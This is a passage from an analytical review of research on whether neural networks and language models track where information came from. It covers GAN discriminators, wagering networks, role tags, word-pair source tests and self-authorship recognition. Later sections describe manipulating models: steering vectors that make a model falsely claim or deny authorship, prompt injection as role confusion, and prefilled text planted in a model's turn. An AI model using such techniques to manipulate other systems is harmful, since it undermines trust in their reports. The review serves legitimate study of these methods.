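A judgement made when an item arrives is useful later only if the network keeps it. Michel proposes that the discriminator's output contains something like a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that refers to where information is stored without copying it. The output combines the pointer with a verdict, such as "101 is internally generated", where 101 is the address of the signal. Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, sketch a version for artificial networks in which a second network reads the activity of the first and outputs the probability that the representation there is accurate. The rest of the system can use this probability as what they call an epistemic tag.

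Each tag has to be bound to its item. Suppose the small agent stores two places for the hidden object, one from the display and one from its own estimate. A signal that one of them is an estimate doesn't help unless it also identifies which one. If the tags were swapped, the agent would rely on its estimate instead of the display. An experimenter who can locate the tags could swap them deliberately and check whether the agent goes to the other place.

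A tag can only preserve a judgement that the network has already made using a label, a comparator or cues, so if that judgement was wrong, the tag is wrong too. The tags of Demin and colleagues record reliability, which is different from source. A blurred observation comes from outside but should get a low reliability value, while a careful guess comes from the network itself but might deserve a high one. A task loss generally rewards tracking how reliable an item is, so a network might well develop reliability tags without source tags.

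### Whether a discriminator has to learn from labels

The discriminator takes its name from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Samuel Gershman proposed in 2019 as a model for the brain. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces synthetic data, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and synthetic pictures and outputs a probability *D* that each one is real. The discriminator's loss is typically −log *D* for a real picture and −log(1 − *D*) for a synthetic one. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

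A GAN's discriminator is trained with explicit source supervision, because its loss uses the correct label, real or generated, for every picture. GANs therefore show that a network can learn to tell the two apart when training scores it on doing so, but they are not evidence that this ability would emerge from training on something else. Kawato and Cortese raise a related objection to comparing the brain to a GAN. Someone has to tell the discriminator which data are real, and assuming that the brain contains such a teacher comes close to assuming a homunculus, a little person in the head who already knows.

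The architecture itself could supply the labels. Whatever came from the generator is synthetic and whatever came from the senses is real, so an item can be labeled by its route without being inspected. In a design by Demin and colleagues, one network turns sensory data into internal representations, while a generator produces sensory data from invented representations. The discriminator learns to tell real pairs of data and representation from synthetic ones, and each pair's label depends on which network produced it.

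I think this reply answers the homunculus objection, but it does not make the GAN an example of emergence.

A designer still has to send the label to the discriminator and add a loss term that scores its outputs. Evolution might have provided both for the brain, but a network trained only on a task has neither. If a system can already read an item's route, a discriminator would be useful mainly where the route is no longer available, as with an old memory, or where activity arises from noise and never passed through the generator.

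GAN training also makes the discriminator's task harder. Demin and colleagues note that if both networks are powerful enough, the generator ends up producing data with the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator then does no better than chance. A system that trained its imagination this way would gradually remove the cues it needs to recognise imagined content.

Demin and colleagues list ways to train the second network without source labels. For example, it could check a sound against visual input, or check whether visual input changes as expected when the system moves. It could also predict the first network's activity and assign a low probability to anything surprising. These methods take their training signal from the data, but they still train a dedicated monitor, and it learns mainly to judge reliability.

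Kawato and Cortese's own proposal, the cognitive reality monitoring network, replaces the labels with a test of consistency. In their theory, the brain contains many pairs of models. For perception, one model in each pair works from raw input towards an abstract description, and the other works from the description back towards the input. For each pair, the monitoring network adds the squared mismatch between the two models' estimates to a weighted squared error in predicting reward. It then converts these totals into responsibility signals, positive numbers that sum to one and are larger for pairs with smaller totals.

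Whether content is classed as real or artificial depends on the entropy of the responsibility signals. With four pairs and signals of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. One pair clearly fits the situation, which corresponds to a GAN discriminator's output of "real". If all four signals are 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits and no pair stands out, which corresponds to "artificial". The system learns only from mismatches and reward errors, so it needs no labels for what is real.

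The proposal avoids explicit source supervision, but Kawato and Cortese specify the monitor in advance, so it would not show a network developing one by itself. The monitor measures whether the models agree with each other, and they could agree about something imagined. A coherent daydream might produce small mismatches and low entropy, while a confusing but real scene might produce the reverse.

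## What a built-in monitor or a trained report adds

Kawato and Cortese's monitor is a theoretical proposal, but other researchers have trained networks with a built-in monitor or source signal, or trained them to give a report. These networks can show what the addition does, but not whether training on the task alone would have produced it. Most of this work concerns confidence (how likely an answer is to be right) rather than where an item came from.

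### A second network that learns to wager

In a wagering experiment, people make a decision and then bet on whether it was right. Someone who does better than chance, but doesn't bet more on right answers than on wrong ones, apparently isn't aware of what they know. The patient GY, for example, has blindsight, so in part of his visual field he can often say where something appeared without being aware of seeing it. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) trained pairs of networks to reproduce such results.

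The first network in each pair learns to reproduce the pattern it receives. The second has a comparator unit for each matching pair of input and output units in the first, with fixed connections that make the comparator calculate the difference between the two. The second network learns to use these differences to place a high or low bet. During training it receives the correct bet, which is high if the first network's answer was right and low if it was wrong.

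Pasquali and colleagues describe the comparison patterns as emerging without supervision. Nobody trains these patterns, but the designers built the connections that produce them. The second network only learns how to turn the differences into a bet. The training target determines whether a small difference suggests that the answer is right, as it does here, or suggests "self", as it does in a comparator for source.

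Pasquali and colleagues used this design for two tasks, with 15 networks in each set. One was to locate a stimulus, either clear or obscured by noise. The other was to judge whether strings of letters followed an artificial grammar, after short or long training. The table gives the share of answers that received a high bet, calculated from the paper's published totals. The last two rows are for people who had not been told the rules of the grammar and people who had.

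| Condition | Networks' accuracy | Networks' high bets after right / wrong answers | People's high bets after right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint stimuli | 78.5% | 37% / 9% | 16% / 23% |
| Clear stimuli | 80% | 63% / 23% | 80% / 20% |
| Grammar, short training or rules unknown | 72% | 51% / 30% | 45% / 33% |
| Grammar, long training or rules known | 98% | 65% / 25% | 73% / 27% |

The paper relies on a different measure, the share of all bets that were advantageous (high after a right answer or low after a wrong one). This share was 48.5% for faint stimuli, which the paper treats as chance, and 66% for clear ones. But a network that always bet high would have reached 80% on the clear stimuli, even with no information about its own accuracy. The shares in the table are more informative. In every condition, the networks bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.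 GY did not do this with faint stimuli, so the networks seem to have had some access to their own accuracy where he had none.

Pasquali and colleagues also used the grammar task to test whether skill at betting transfers. They first trained the second network to bet on random patterns, only half of which the first network had been able to learn. They then reset the first network and kept the second network's weights fixed, so the second network's bets on letter strings relied on what it had learned from the unrelated patterns. A trained monitor can therefore generalise to some extent, but this one was still trained on correct answers about when to bet high.

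In a third simulation, which had no comparator, the first network learned which of four decks of cards to choose from. The second read the first one's hidden units and learned from each card whether a high bet would have paid off. When the second network had a low learning rate, good betting lagged behind good choices, as it does in people. With a high rate, it followed them closely. In all three simulations the second network learned about success and did not have to judge whether an item came from inside or outside.

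### Removing a built-in self-model

Removing a monitor after training can show what role it plays. Phua (2025) used this method in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* with agents that move around a small grid, see one of two cues and later report which they saw. Each agent has a workspace, which is a memory with four slots. A separate module, the self-model, receives the workspace contents, the agent's recurrent state and its intended action. The agent's confidence output takes input only from the self-model.

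The agents learned to act by imitating a program that knew the right actions. An extra loss term trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own intended answer was correct. The training therefore supervised confidence explicitly, but not source.

Phua then replaced the self-model's activity with zeros in 20 agents, each trained from a different seed. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.5% to 88.2%. Phua also scored the confidence signal by how often it was higher on a right answer than on a wrong one. That score fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance.

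The wiring made both results very likely. The part of the agent that chooses actions read the workspace directly and received nothing from the self-model, so removing the self-model could hardly affect its choices. The confidence output received input only from the self-model. It settled at a nearly constant value of about 0.54, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Other tests are more informative about how the module works. Confidence also fell to chance when Phua shuffled the self-model's activity or replaced it with noise, so the content of that activity mattered, not just its presence. Disabling the workspace while leaving the self-model intact had the same effect. In one of the 20 runs, the intact self-model produced no useful confidence, even though training had given it the correct answers.

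These results establish what the module does in agents that Phua designed to have it. They don't show that an agent would develop such a module, or that the task requires one. Phua leaves open whether agents could learn good confidence estimates from reward alone, without labels for correctness. The task does define a suitable reward. A bet earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and declining to bet earns nothing. At 88.5% accuracy, an agent that always bets averages 0.77 points, while one that bets only when it is right averages 0.885. Even perfect confidence estimates would therefore add only about 0.12 points on average, a fairly weak incentive to develop them.

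### Telling a network whether its input is a sound or an image

Asking whether something was seen or heard is closer to asking about its source. In *The effects of implementing phenomenology in a deep neural network*, Bensemann and Witbrock (2021) tested whether this information helps a network learn. They used 30 classes of handwritten characters and 30 spoken words, and converted the words into images of the same size as the characters. In one task the network had to distinguish all 60 classes. In the other, each character shared a class with a word, so there were only 30 classes.

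The researchers first trained networks on the classes alone. They also trained a simple learner, using the correct labels, to tell from a hidden layer whether the input was a sound or an image. It exceeded 99% accuracy in three of the four conditions, often after a single epoch of a 500-epoch training run. Modality could therefore be decoded from that layer even though the network's loss did not include it. This is weak evidence of monitoring, because characters and converted sounds look quite different.

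Bensemann and Witbrock then gave the learner's verdict to a new network as one extra input, alongside the original image or sound. They trained each type of network 30 times. Two of the four conditions used a network design they had tuned for the other task.

| Task | Design tuned for | Best loss on held-out data, with the extra input | Training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes | 60 classes | Better | Less |
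| 30 classes | 30 classes | No reliable difference | Less |
| 60 classes | 30 classes | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 30 classes | 60 classes | Worse | No reliable difference |

Another network had calculated the extra input from the same image or sound, so it gave the new network no additional information about the class (its value given the input, in the terms used earlier, is zero). Any benefit must come from making the classes easier to learn. That seems more likely with 60 classes, where knowing the modality rules out half of them, than with 30, where it rules out none. The only improvement in loss occurred with 60 classes, but it disappeared with the other network design.

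It is also unclear whether the faster training depends on the information in the extra input. With 60 classes, the network reached its best loss sooner than the baseline did, but not reliably sooner than a control network whose extra input was always 1. Bensemann and Witbrock did not have the resources to run this control with 30 classes, so that information might not explain the faster training there either.

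The new network received the modality as a label, so it did not have to infer it. Every item also came from outside the network, so the study does not test reality monitoring.

### A head trained to name the rule

A 2026 experiment, published on a personal blog with code and logs, tested how a trained report affects the network that produces it. Nobody appears to have reviewed the experiment, and it concerns rules rather than sources. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives two whole numbers below 97 and has to combine them. The correct operation depends on a rule that the network must work out from the numbers.

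In the code for the same author's earlier experiments, one simple rule adds two numbers if the first is the remainder of some square number divided by 97, and multiplies them otherwise. The answer is the remainder when the sum or product is divided by 97. For example, 4 and 10 give 14, but 5 and 10 give 50 because no square number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97.

The author trained three versions of the same network. One had an extra output, called a head, that had to name the rule in use, one had a head trained on random labels, and one had no extra head. All three solved the task equally well. With a composite rule, the naming head led to a separately readable form of the rule in every run, while the other two versions never developed one. With a simple rule, this form appeared in all five runs with the naming head and in about two of five without it.

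Most of the post's numbers are only in its logs, and it doesn't give the number of runs that used the composite rule. The earlier code specifies four layers with 64 numbers at each position, or 128 for its most complex rule, and five seeds by default. It trains on 80% of the 9,409 possible pairs. If the later experiment was of similar size, the results come from a few very small networks.

With the naming head, the composite rule was almost perfectly readable by epoch 1,000, when the network was still performing at chance on the main task, and it stayed readable for 40,000 epochs. Without the naming head, the rule became fairly readable early on, then less readable as training continued, although accuracy stayed high.

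This follows partly from the design, because the naming head in the earlier code is a single linear layer that reads the network's final state and is given the correct rule during training. If such a head succeeds, a linear probe at the same point must succeed too. The networks without a naming head solved the task just as well, so good performance evidently doesn't require a separately readable variable. However, a failed probe may also mean that the network holds the rule in a form the probe can't read.

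The author concludes that self-description is a precondition for a separate representation of the rule. This conclusion is too strong for the simple rule, which sometimes became readable without any report. The control with random labels tests the effect of having an extra output but not the effect of having an informative one, because a network can only memorise random labels.

A rule that can be read from a network's activity may not be the one that produces its answer. In the earlier experiments, the author edited the activity representing the rule, and the naming head often switched to the new rule while the network's answer did not. The size of this effect is unclear because the earlier post's summary reports that the head followed the edit 85% to 99% of the time, but its table includes values as low as 51%.

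Phua used a trained readout for a similar purpose. To keep the memory of the cue from fading before the agent had to report it, Phua added a loss term that trained the readout to recover information about the cue from the workspace at every step. Unlike an ordinary probe, this readout helped shape the network's weights, so anyone who later found the cue in the workspace could not attribute its presence to the main task alone.

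The same problem would arise with source. Suppose an experimenter trains the small agent to report "shown" or "estimated" through an extra output, and then finds *S* in its hidden state. That training may have created *S*, even if the agent would have found the object just as well without it. Removing the output afterwards wouldn't help, because the weights would already have changed. The experimenter would need to compare this agent with agents that never had the output, and preferably with agents whose extra output reports some other fact about the episode.

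## Language models asked who supplied an item

Researchers can ask a chatbot in words who supplied an item, which they can't do with an agent that only moves. However, the chatbot's input usually contains the answer.

### What a chat transcript gives away

A language model reads the separate messages of a chat as one string of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that code called a chat template builds this string by giving every message a role and placing markers around it. The usual roles are "system" for general instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Model families use different markers, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records those used by the models it tested.

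These role tags are labels supplied to the model. If a user asks "Which of us suggested Lisbon?", the model can find "Lisbon" in the transcript and read the tag on that message, so a correct answer may show only that it read the tag.

When a text's style and its role tag disagree, models generally seem to rely more on the style, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found by probing four models. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models also learned to use position as an unintended cue, identifying a role partly by how close the text was to the start of the input.

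### Word pairs in an immediate test

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, by Saurabh Ranjan, Konstantina Sokratous and Brian Odegaard, tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. Each trial presented a word with either its partner or a blank. The model had to repeat the partner or fill in the blank with a word of its own. It then rated how related the two words were, judged whether the partner was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

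The immediate test had two versions, one done in a single reply and the other over four successive messages. In each version, every model judged 144 supplied words and 144 of its own. All six models identified every one of their own words, but their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), got 94.4% right in the single reply and 100% over four messages. The smallest Gemma got only 47.9% right over four messages, so it called more than half of the supplied words its own. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on its own words, so that score means little without the score on supplied words.

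Some of the errors began before the source judgement. In the single-reply version, the smallest Gemma failed to repeat the supplied word on 63% of trials. If the user supplies "bed" and "sleep" and the model writes "pillow" instead of "sleep", the scoring counts "internal" as wrong, although the model did come up with "pillow". Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the question is ill-posed in such cases. Copying errors don't explain all the wrong answers, however, because over four messages the same model repeated 129 of the 144 supplied words correctly and still called only 53.5% of those "external".

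In this task, a model could look up who supplied the partner word by checking the user's message, which contains either the word or a blank. The role tags don't show who supplied it, because the model writes the partner word in its own turn whether it copies or invents it.

### The same question after a delay

In the delayed test, each conversation began with 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them complete. The instructions then changed. The model saw only the first word of each pair and judged who had supplied the second. Half of the conversations included feedback after every response. Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations per model in each condition, for 72,000 source judgements in total.

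Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of supplied words and 38.5% of their own. Copying errors again explain little of the inaccuracy on supplied words, because accuracy was still only 79.1% for those the models had repeated correctly.

During a delay, a person's memory of the word pairs fades, but a model's context window still contains them, including the blanks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a series of classic memory experiments, and the models remembered more, even when told to imitate people. Ordinary forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. To score well, a model had to find the right pair in a longer text and identify whether it had a blank, and most apparently did this badly.

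Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default. If a long conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs could have dropped out of the input. The model would then actually have lost the information and had to guess.

An earlier paper, *Memory Traces* (Chauvet, 2024), suggested that language models keep little information about sources. It based this on how well a model with 7 billion parameters recalled words from related or rhyming cues. The experiment included no question about source, so the suggestion was speculative.

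### Separating ability from bias

The models' scores of 76.3% on supplied words and 38.5% on their own words may reflect a preference for answering "external" rather than better recognition of supplied words. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% and 0% without any ability to tell the two apart. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the tendency to prefer one answer.

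Take "external" as the positive answer. The hit rate is the share of supplied words that the models called external, 76.3%. The false-alarm rate is the share of their own words that they called external, which is 100% − 38.5% = 61.5%. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the difference between the two positions:

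*d*′ = *z*(0.763) − *z*(0.615) ≈ 0.717 − 0.293 ≈ 0.42

A *d*′ of 0 means no ability. In the earlier example of perceived and imagined signals whose average strengths were 2 standard deviations apart, *d*′ was 2. The preference for one answer, called the criterion, is minus the average of the two positions:

criterion = −½ (0.717 + 0.293) ≈ −0.51

A negative value means a lean towards the positive answer, which here is "external". The models gave that answer on about 69% of trials, although only half the words were supplied. With no lean, a *d*′ of 0.42 would give about 58% accuracy on each kind of word. The models averaged 57%, so the lean mainly changed which words they got wrong rather than how many.

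| Delayed test, all models | Supplied words called external | Own words called external | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Feedback removed the overall lean but did not improve the overall ability to tell the sources apart.

These pooled figures hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d*′ for each conversation and then averaged the results. They treated "internal" as the positive answer, which reverses the sign of the criterion but doesn't change *d*′. Without feedback, most models had a *d*′ near 0. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. A *d*′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy when a model favors neither answer. The pooled value of 0.42 combines one model that did the task fairly well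 with several that were close to guessing, so it isn't typical of any of them.

The bias was also uneven. A variant of the larger Gemma, trained to tolerate compression, labeled all of its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback.

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy on supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, in which perceived items carry more perceptual and contextual detail. Response bias is a simpler explanation. Most models were biased towards answering "internal" in the immediate test and "external" in the delayed test, so the apparent reversal in which words were easier may largely be a reversal in this bias.

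The wording of the delayed test could have contributed to this. The question displayed only the first word of the pair, which the user had supplied on every trial. A model that answered about the displayed word instead of its missing partner would always answer "external". An experimenter could check this by displaying the partner instead.

### Feedback and the model whose answers inverted

The feedback marked answers right or wrong and also identified the sources of words. During the word-pair phase, the message after a supplied word labeled the last trial as "perceived", and messages about the model's own words followed a similar pattern. In the test phase, the feedback gave the correct source of the word just judged. With feedback, the transcript therefore contained written source labels, which amount to explicit source supervision within the conversation, although the model's weights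 did not change.

Feedback also made it possible to score above chance without remembering anything about the words. Suppose a test has five supplied words and five of the model's own in random order. A guesser who keeps count of the answers revealed so far and always picks the source with more words remaining will be right about 65% of the time. Llama 3.3 reached a *d*′ of 2.28 with feedback in the shorter conversations, well above what counting alone could achieve. However, its confidence became misleading. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about a third of the time, partly because it differed between the two kinds of word.

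The smallest Gemma did worse than chance. Its *d*′ in the shorter conversations with feedback was −0.95, meaning it called its own words external more often than it called supplied words external. Without a bias toward either answer, this corresponds to about 32% accuracy, and reversing every answer would raise it to about 68%. Answers this consistently wrong must have depended on something related to the source, which the model linked to the wrong source.

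Ranjan and colleagues suggest the inversion might be an extreme form of the oversensitivity to contradictory feedback that other researchers have found in language models. They did not examine the models' internal activity, so the cause remains unknown.

The layout of the messages may have contributed to the inversion. The feedback about each word appeared in the message that introduced the next one, so a model that linked a word to the label beside it would pick up the previous word's source. With five words of each kind in random order, neighbouring words share a source 4 times in 9. This mistake would lower accuracy to about 44%, which is below chance but not low enough to explain the whole inversion.

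### Active parameters

Ranjan and colleagues also link performance to the number of active parameters. Llama 4, the largest model in the study, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many subnetworks and uses only some of them for each word. Only about 17 billion of its parameters are active at a time, and it did no better than smaller models on several measures. The other five models use all their parameters for every word.

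The table gives the odds of a correct judgement in the delayed test, combining results with and without feedback. "Compression-trained" marks the variants that Google trained to tolerate compression.

| Model | Active parameters | Odds relative to the smallest Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, compression-trained | 12 billion | 1.22 |
| Llama 4 | 17 billion | 1.46 |
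| Gemma 3 27B, compression-trained | 27 billion | 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 4.53 |

The order fits the claim, but the evidence is limited. The six models come from two families, and the four Gemma models cover only two sizes, with two variants of each. Only one model is a mixture of experts. Most of the trend comes from Llama 3.3, which differs from the others in more than size, for example in its training data. The smallest Gemma is also an awkward baseline, because its inverted answers under feedback lowered its accuracy and made every other model look better.

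A better test of the claim would compare several mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones from the same family. Running more conversations would not help, since the claim compares models and there are only six. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Did I See It or Think It?*, where a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, did worse than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. They note that their comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

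### Telling a picture from its caption

An experimenter who can remove an item's label can more easily test whether a model looks up that label or judges by the item's features. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) did this in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, using models that accept both images and text. They paired each image with a caption describing a different scene, then asked what was in the image or the caption. Both sources are external, so this is source monitoring but not reality monitoring.

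Their measure, selectivity, is the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share that came from the other one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference for the requested source. Ten of the 11 models scored above 0, and the best came close to 1. Models whose input format marks where an image begins and ends generally did better, but those without markers were also older.

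Hua and colleagues then tested three of the best models with the markers removed or swapped between image and caption. Selectivity fell in both cases but stayed clearly above 0. If a model used only the markers, its selectivity should have dropped to 0 when they were removed, and its answers should have reversed when they were swapped. If it used only the content, neither change should have mattered. When the markers and the content pointed to different sources, the models relied more on the content.

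This average combines very different results for the two questions. The models still answered questions about the image accurately, but their selectivity on questions about the caption fell to around 0. This is plausibly because the input contains other text but nothing else that looks like an image. One of the models hardly needed the markers when the researchers called the caption "text", but relied on them heavily when they called it a "document".

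The models could also use labels with no helpful meaning. When "Dax" marked the image and "Wug" the caption, two of the three models reported almost perfectly what belonged to each label. The models could therefore both read a label and infer a source from cues, and how much they relied on each depended on how distinctive the content was.

In another experiment, Hua and colleagues looked for something like a source tag. They ran a model with the markers in place, saved its internal activity at the image and caption positions, and inserted that activity into a run without the markers. For questions about the caption, selectivity rose from near 0 to about 0.6 in two of the models, and less in the third. The marker had evidently left information in the representation of the caption itself, which the model could still use after the marker was gone. This is close to the stored tag described earlier,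 except that it came from a supplied label and not from a judgement by the model.

They also used 4,000 examples to train small additions to a model's internal activity that would make the model answer from the wrong source. Applying these additions at the markers in the early and middle layers brought one model's selectivity close to −1 on new examples. This is strong evidence that activity at those positions can control which source the model reports, but weaker evidence about how the model normally chooses, since the additions may produce the wrong answer through a mechanism the model does not otherwise use.

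A simple probe, by contrast, was uninformative. It separated image from caption material with 99.9% accuracy before the language part of the model had processed anything, because the two kinds of input already differ, as handwritten characters and spoken words do in Bensemann and Witbrock's study.

### What the models had already learned

All of these models were pretrained on text that includes many passages in which people discuss where information came from, such as "you told me that" or "I must have imagined it". Chat training then gave them conversations with role tags, and may well have included questions about who said what. The word-pair prompts also defined "internal" and "external". When Llama 3.3 answers correctly, it may be applying what it learned from this training and these definitions. Its success shows that a trained model can report a source, but not that a task loss alone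 would lead a network to track one.

The failures are equally hard to interpret. A model that misidentifies the source of its own words after a delay might lack the source information, or it might have it and misinterpret the question. Ranjan and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Comparing each model with its untuned version would help, although both would still have learned from human talk about sources.

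Training with role tags does not guarantee that a model represents its own messages as a distinct category. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 chat models for an internal representation that distinguishes the model's own messages from user and system messages, and 12 did not have one.

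## Language models asked whether they produced a text

Researchers have also asked language models whether they wrote a whole text. The question can mean "Does this resemble what you write?" or "Did you produce this here, in this conversation?" A model can answer the first from style, or from how predictable the text is to it, even if it has never processed the text before, but to answer the second it needs some trace of its earlier computation. If a user pastes in a paragraph that another copy of the model wrote yesterday, the paragraph fully resembles the model's writing, but the model did not produce it in this conversation.

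Such a trace could be the internal activity that a transformer computes at every position in the text and can use when it processes later words. This activity depends only on the text up to that position, so a model that starts a new turn either still has it stored or computes the same activity again. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *emergent introspective awareness in large language models* thought instead that a model generates each turn entirely separately, which would seem to leave it no earlier state to use.

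No model can detect the insertion of exactly the words it would have written, because its internal activity is the same as if it had written them. A model can only check how well the words match what it was predicting just before they appeared, as a comparator does. Suppose the model gave a word probability *p*, and someone inserting a word would choose that word with probability *q*. If inserted words and the model's own are equally common, the odds that the word was inserted are *q*/*p*. If inserted words are picked at random from a list of 50, and the model gave a word on that list a 1 in 10,000 chance, the odds are 200 to 1 that it was inserted. If the model gave the same word an even chance, the odds are 25 to 1 that the word is its own.

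### Llama 3 and its own writing

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, had the chat and base versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 summarise articles or continue passages. They later showed each model one text at a time, either its own or a person's, and asked whether it had written it. The score is the share of pairs in which "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one, so guessing gives 50%.

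The chat model scored 66%, 61% and 57% on three sets of texts. On the fourth it scored 52%, which could be due to chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

The chat model did better when it was given both texts side by side, partly because its own were usually longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from a person's, but it mostly lost the ability to tell it from other chat models' writing. It seems to have recognised how chatbots write in general, and little that was specific to its own writing.

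Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, would have been an excellent cue in the set of continued passages, where the chat model's own text had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was never above 0.16, so the model apparently made little use of this cue.

A model's internal activity can also contain far more information about authorship than its answers do. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a probe on the activity of several models as they read news summaries of one or two sentences. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probe ranked a summary by the model above one by a person about 99% of the time, even when the model had not seen the original article. Ranking by perplexity did no better than chance without the article. This result shows only that authorship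 can be decoded from the activity. The model's summaries were also compared only with human writing, so the probe may have detected features that machine-written summaries share.

### A vector for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the activity behind the chat model's answers. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly identified both its own text and the human one, averaged its activity for each kind of text, and subtracted one average from the other. They removed the parts of the difference that only reflected answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or "I" or "he". The result was a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity.

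Adding this vector in layers 14 to 16, around the middle of the network, made the model claim to have written almost every text, including those written by people. Subtracting it made the model deny having written almost every text. Removing the vector from the activity at layer 16 reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, but had no effect on unrelated tasks with the same answer format, or on the base model.

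In all three cases, claims of authorship rose or fell both for the model's own texts and for texts by others. In signal detection terms, the vector shifted the criterion, so these results are less informative about recognition than they seem.

Another intervention is harder to explain this way. The researchers added the vector to the model's activity only at the words of a text, not at the answer. This still changed the model's judgement of that text, even when it had to choose which of two texts it had written, where a general willingness to claim authorship would favour neither. The vector can therefore act as a cue attached to a particular text.

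The vector can control the model's answer, but it seems to account for only a small part of the model's ability to tell its own writing from a person's. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the texts, the model became less confident in the correct answer on 53% to 58% of trials, depending on the test. If removing it had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, and one of the four results could be due to chance.

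The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. In the base version too, the vector responded more to the model's own texts, but its strength correlated with the answer only in the chat version, and only weakly (about 0.1). The base model apparently contained some of the relevant information but did not use it.

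### Whether exposure to its own outputs matters

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model must have encountered its own outputs to recognise them, and that the chat version did so during training after pretraining. This fits the earlier argument that ordinary pretraining gives a model little reason to recognise its own words.

The paper's best evidence for this comes from text length. Before the texts were trimmed, both the chat model and the base model used length to decide which text was theirs. The chat model had learned to attribute longer texts to itself, which was usually right. The base model had not learned this and attributed them to someone else, although its own texts were longer too.

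Comparing the two versions still can't isolate the effect of exposure, because chat training also teaches a model, among other things, to answer questions and to write in an assistant's recognisable style. A base model may score 50% because it doesn't treat "Did you write this?" as a question about itself. A chat model could learn from examples by people or other models that assistants write long, cheerful answers, without ever training on its own text. This would explain why it couldn't tell its writing from that of other chat models. Ackerman and Panickssery offer a different explanation, that similar training makes all such models write alike.

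A cleaner test would train two chat versions of the same base model, one on its own replies and the other on another model's replies of similar length, style and quality. If exposure matters, the version trained on its own replies should be better at recognising its own writing. Even that result would only show that the model can detect resemblance to its own writing, because the texts in the test come from outside the conversation.

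### Edits inside a model's own story

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and a second model (sometimes the same one) rewrite part of it, then asked the first model to identify which part had changed. The study used six models and 36,000 stories. Accuracy was consistently better than random guessing but varied substantially with the pair of models. It also depended on which model in the pair did the editing, so model A might easily find model B's edits while B struggled to find A's. Edits near the beginning and end of a story were the hardest to find.

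Accuracy also declined in longer stories. Some decline is expected if longer stories offer more places to choose from, because the accuracy of random guessing also falls. With *n* equally likely places, it is 1/*n*, or 20% for five places and 10% for ten.

A model could do this task without recognizing its own style, because a passage can stand out from the surrounding text even to a reader unfamiliar with either author's writing. An experimenter could test for this by giving the same edited stories to a third model. If the model that wrote the stories does no better than the third model, it is detecting a change of style rather than a departure from its own style.

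### Prefills that argue against the model's preferences

Prefilling a model's response comes closer to testing whether it can tell what it produced, because the role tags mark the inserted text as the model's own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*) gave models harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text into the model's turn that argued for the option it did not prefer.

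They inserted it in one of three places: the reasoning before the answer, the opening words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked whether someone had inserted any of its previous text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. In the main experiment, the model under test had written the inserted text, on instruction, in a separate conversation.

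Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these prefills and none of its untampered replies. Wang and colleagues distinguish this detection from resistance, in which the model's final position differs from the prefill's, whether or not the model flags anything.

| Where the text was inserted | Flagged | Flagged when the text imitated natural replies | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
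|---|---|---|---|---|
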